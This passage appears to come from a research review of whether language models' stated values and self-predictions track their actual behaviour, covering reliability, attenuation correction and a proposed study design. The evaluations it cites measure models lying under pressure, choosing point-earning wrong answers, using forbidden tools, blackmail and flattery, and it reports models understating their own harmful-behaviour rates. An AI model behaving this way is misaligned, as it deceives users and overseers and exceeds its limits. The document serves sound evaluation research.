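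The same applies to values. A model's answer to "How important is religion in your life?" poorly predicts whether it would advise a user to miss a religious festival for a work meeting. Asking how strongly it would support attending the festival should work much better. But each specific question covers only a few situations, and a researcher who needs a new question for every situation could often test the behaviour directly.

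### Whether averaging improves prediction

Testing whether averaging helps requires comparing how well a single-prompt estimate and the average each correlate with the same outcome. Shen et al. and *Knowing But Not Doing* report only the correlation for the average, so the weak correlations they found may or may not be better than those from a single prompt. A search found no study that makes this comparison for averaging, consistency filtering or consistency training.

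Across existing studies, how similar the estimate is to the outcome seems to matter more than whether it is averaged across prompts. Chiu and colleagues averaged over five templates and both orders and found no useful correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas. Slama and colleagues used no paraphrases and found correlations above 0.9 with donation advice. The studies differ in too many other ways to measure the effect of averaging, but they show that averaging is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high correlation.

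The data to test averaging may already exist, because Shen and colleagues asked each survey question in nine versions. One could correlate the action ratings with the answers from each version alone, then with averages over two to nine versions. Averaging might, for example, double the correlation from 0.15 to 0.30. If the correlation was already 0.30 with single versions and did not rise, wording noise was not limiting the prediction.

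Filtering needs a stricter comparison because a filter keeps the questions on which a model leans strongly, and outcomes on these questions may be easier to predict from any estimate. Researchers should compare the filtered and unfiltered estimates on the same outcomes and report how many outcomes the filtered estimate leaves without a prediction.

Training is harder to assess because it can change the behaviour as well as the answers. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had been trained on, but that behaviour also changed, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. Since consistency training can also shift behaviour it doesn't target, a researcher would have to remeasure both the value estimate and the behaviour afterwards.

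## Separating noisy measurement from failed prediction

A value estimate may correlate weakly with a model's behaviour because the value has little to do with the behaviour, or because noise in the measurements hides a real relationship. Using more prompt variants helps only if noise is the problem, so a researcher needs to know which explanation applies.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Charles Spearman, a psychologist, worked out the effect of noise on correlations in 1904:

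> observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the estimate × reliability of the behaviour score)

The true correlation is the correlation we would observe if neither measure had random error. Random error shrinks the observed correlation, an effect called *attenuation*. Each reliability is a number from 0 to 1, like the generalizability coefficient.

Suppose the true correlation between values and behaviour is 0.5 and the behaviour score has a reliability of 0.80. If the value estimate has a reliability of 0.35, about what Hung found for profiles averaged over five instruments and five repeats, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.35 × 0.80) = 0.26.

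Averaging over more variants makes the estimate more reliable. If its reliability is now *r*, then with *n* times as many variants of the same kind it becomes

> *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With four times as many prompt variants, the reliability rises from 0.35 to 0.68 and the expected correlation from 0.26 to 0.37. With unlimited variants, the correlation would reach 0.45 but not 0.5, because the behaviour score would still be noisy.

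An observed correlation of 0.26 can therefore mean different things:

| Reliability of the estimate | Reliability of the behaviour score | Implied true correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

In the top row, more prompt variants would help. In the middle row, the researcher should measure the behaviour more thoroughly. In the bottom row, the estimate itself is a weak predictor.

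A researcher can find the reliability of an estimate by splitting the prompt variants into two random halves, correlating their scores, and applying the formula above with *n* = 2. If the halves correlate at 0.21, the full set has a reliability of 0.35. This method captures only errors that differ between the halves, so the correction does not remove systematic errors such as a slot preference.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, and its results are uncertain when the reliabilities are low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the observed correlations and reliabilities alongside the corrected figures.

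### Behaviour scores are noisy too

The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured behaviour. It equals the square root of the behaviour score's reliability. Human data also have a noise ceiling. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), it was 0.90 for predicting survey averages across societies, because about a fifth of the variation between societies came from sampling respondents.

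For some behaviours the ceiling may be close to zero. Kocielnik and colleagues asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task, then gave them the task. They ran each model under about 54 settings that differed in temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated intentions with behaviour across them. When a model stated its intentions and did the task in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to results for people.

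The correlation for sycophancy fell sharply when the questionnaire and the behavioural test were in separate conversations. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared the behaviour itself across conversations, the differences between settings reappeared almost perfectly for implicit bias, partly for honesty, and not at all for sycophancy. No questionnaire given in another conversation could therefore have predicted the sycophancy differences. The 0.40 correlation is also hard to interpret, because a model with its earlier answers in context may act in line with them. The errors in the two measures are then not independent, and noise can raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

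Another weakness of a broad behaviour score is that it depends on the choice of tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of requests that are harmful or only look harmful. The models answered either directly or inside one of three *scaffolds*, software that adds steps such as criticising a draft or splitting up the task. The analysis covered 60,112 scored replies.

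For the five models with complete data, the generalizability coefficient of the average safety score was 0.251 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.879). If a perfectly measured value had a true correlation of 0.5 with general safety, its observed correlation with this score would be 0.25, or between 0 and 0.47 across the confidence interval. Alternative analyses gave coefficients from 0.00 to 0.58, so five or six models are too few to tell whether such a score is reliable. Gringras projects that twelve benchmarks and eight ways of running the models would raise the coefficient to only 0.51.

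Collecting more replies per benchmark would help little, because the largest share of the random variance, 59%, came from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. These differences may well be real, since a model that avoids social bias may not resist flattery. Researchers would do better to predict each behaviour separately than an average of all four.

Even a single behaviour can depend on the test conditions. A scaffold that split questions into parts made Claude Opus 4.6 more sycophantic by 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 less sycophantic by 18.8 points on the same items. Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers changed most benchmark scores by about 5 to 20 points, although Gringras also scored the two formats differently.

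### A questionnaire with both reliabilities measured

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows how the correction works. He wrote 300 items about language model habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and had 25 models answer each item 30 times. The answers formed five traits, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits. The reliability of these ratings, averaged for each model, ranged from 0.31 to 0.62.

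The questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. After correcting for noise in both measures, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because its human ratings were the most reliable but correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-reports.

Verbosity was the exception. Its correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction, but the estimate is imprecise. With 25 models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and applying the same correction to both ends gives −0.32 to 1.24, which excludes almost nothing. Self-reported verbosity was also barely correlated with the number of words the models wrote (0.12).

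Contreras also wrote four-option scenarios about the same habits, but the scenarios and the rating items ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). The alphas above 0.93 therefore show reliability for only one question format. The correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings of responsiveness, a trait close to helpfulness, was 0.18 when people rated the replies and 0.53 when language models did. The questionnaire and the automated judges may share a bias, which would be another reason their errors are not independent. In a study that scores behaviour only with a language model, this shared bias could look like successful prediction.

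### Self-predictions against a baseline from other models

Blandfort and Pawar add a control that most studies of values and behaviour lack, a prediction made without consulting the model at all. Their nine behavioural evaluations cover:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans;
- giving up a correct answer when a user objects;
- accuracy on knowledge questions;
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points;
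- using forbidden tools under pressure;
- breaking an airline's policy for an insistent customer;
- handing such a customer over to a human;
- lying under pressure;
- harmful acts such as blackmail.

The 12 model entries come from nine models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each count twice, with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation consists of many situations. In the evaluation that measures how often a model abandons correct answers, each situation is an academic subject. A good prediction identifies the subjects in which this happens most. Blandfort and Pawar correlated predicted and measured rates across situations, separately for each model and evaluation.

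They estimated a noise ceiling for every combination by simulating repeated measurements from the observed rates. They dropped six combinations with a reliability below 0.5, and nine in which the model never showed the behaviour, so there was nothing to predict. The table gives the average correlation over the remaining 93 combinations and the median share of the noise ceiling that each method reached. The row about two values covers only 81 of these combinations, because that question doesn't apply to the knowledge test.

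| Basis of the prediction | Correlation | Share of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model asked about itself, given a description | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model asked which of two values it would put first | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Same items, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Same items, other models asked about themselves | 0.35 | 0.47 |
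| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The 0.24 may not reflect even modest self-knowledge, because models did about as well when the question was about AI agents in general (the difference of 0.03 is within the margin of error). A model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as its own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe how AI assistants usually behave, not how they themselves behave.

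The baseline of 0.53 is high because many situations affect all models in the same way. It was 0.89 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, but −0.09 for breaking airline policy. To estimate how much of a model's reliable variation is its own, Blandfort and Pawar use

> model-specific share = 1 − (baseline correlation / noise ceiling)²

If the baseline correlation is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the model-specific share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)² ≈ 0.56. This share was about 0.04 for knowledge questions and 0.97 for airline policy. A failed self-prediction on the knowledge questions is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because there was hardly anything specific to the model to know. It is much stronger evidence on airline policy, where the correlation for self-reports was only 0.01.

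Self-reports based on a description added nothing detectable beyond what the baseline already predicted (0.04, interval −0.06 to 0.14). Predictions based on the exact items added a little (0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20), though this could still come from reading the items well.

### Why noise in the answers is not the main cause

Blandfort and Pawar found a split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95 for the models' repeated predictions, and they had already excluded behaviour scores with a reliability below 0.5. At the lowest of these reliabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 times the true one. As a rough guide, correcting for this would raise an observed correlation of 0.04 to 0.06, and one of 0.24 to 0.38. Asking the models the same question more often could raise the correlations even less, because part of the correction is for noise in the behaviour scores.

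Many self-reports failed in a way that averaging can't fix. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the individual answers were exactly 0, a prediction that the model would never do the thing in question. An answer of 0 for every situation is perfectly stable but can't show which situations are riskier. On harmful behaviours, models also gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

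The reliability figure comes from repeating the same prompt, so it alone doesn't rule out noise from wording. Blandfort and Pawar also tested rewordings and found no single better one. In the follow-up, describing the situation in the third person lowered the correlation for self-reports from 0.11 to 0.07, and more informal language helped only in isolated cases. However, they didn't average predictions over a large set of wordings.

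Another possibility is that the models imagined different situations from the ones in the tests. To check, Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured behaviour in those. Demographic bias was the only case where the models' answers matched their behaviour better in the new scenarios than in the original tests.

### Training on a model's own record

Models can learn through fine-tuning to predict their own behaviour, but only narrowly. Blandfort and Pawar measured a form of agreement bias in four models by comparing how often each affirmed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" and when it meant answering "no". The bias varied between models. The researchers then trained each model to state how often it had answered "yes" to a given kind of question.

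On topics left out of training, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predicted and measured gaps rose from 0.46 to at least 0.74. But the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 0.27 for Llama and 0.04 to 0.12 for the other three models.

After this training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The cross-model baseline also rose, by 0.13, because training had made Llama behave more like the other models. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. The four models showed no consistent gains on knowledge questions or on giving up correct answers.

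Models learned to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word, without getting better at describing their general behaviour. Llama's accuracy on these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, while its average self-report correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19.

### A test for averaged value estimates

This evidence leaves open whether a well-averaged value questionnaire predicts behaviour. In the study's closest method, the model predicts which of two values it would put first. With a questionnaire, researchers instead infer a value from answers to many items, which can work even if the model can't predict its own behaviour. The evaluations also mostly measure misconduct, which models have a reason to deny, unlike a preference for tradition or family.

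The same controls would work for value questionnaires, in a study with these steps:

1. *Measure the estimate's reliability.* Give every model many items in several wordings, with balanced option order and reverse-keyed items. Compare halves that share neither wordings nor items.
2. *Measure the behaviour's reliability.* Observe each model in many situations where the value matters, in separate conversations. Compare halves that use different situations, because repeats of one situation show only that the model is consistent there.
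3. *Hold out situations.* Use one set of situations to choose the items, the scoring and any consistency filter, then test the prediction once on another set.
4. *Subtract the other models.* For each model, take the average of the other models away from both the value estimate and the behaviour in each situation.
5. *Correlate the differences*, and report the observed correlation, both reliabilities and the corrected correlation.

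Held-out situations matter because chance patterns are easy to find. On the situations that Blandfort and Pawar used for development, models' predictions about themselves seemed to reflect self-knowledge in two evaluations, with advantages of 0.21 and 0.17 over predictions for other models. On the held-out situations, the advantages were −0.11 and 0.03.

Subtracting the other models' results removes what the models have in common. Suppose nearly every model tells the truth about a diagnosis and lies about an unwanted gift. Questionnaire answers that put honesty about health above honesty about gifts will predict any model's choices, even those of models that never answered the questionnaire. After the subtraction, the prediction holds only if a model with an above-average honesty estimate is more truthful than other models in the same situations.

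Subtracting the behaviour common to all models makes the test harder because it removes true variance but leaves the noise. Suppose the true variance in behaviour across situations is 0.09, of which 0.07 is common to all models, and the noise variance is 0.01. The reliability is 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 before the subtraction and about 0.02/0.03 = 0.67 after it. The researcher therefore has to calculate both reliabilities from the differences that remain after the subtraction, or the correction for noise will be too small.

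Knowing both reliabilities also allows a more exact comparison of single wordings with averages. If wording noise lowered the correlation, averaging over more wordings should raise it by the amount the two formulas predict, for example from 0.26 to 0.37 with four times as many wordings.

Averaging would also reduce the number of models needed. By the usual formula, a study needs about 110 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26 across models, but only about 55 if the correlation is 0.37. Meyer and colleagues tested about that many (56), but Contreras had fewer than half as many.
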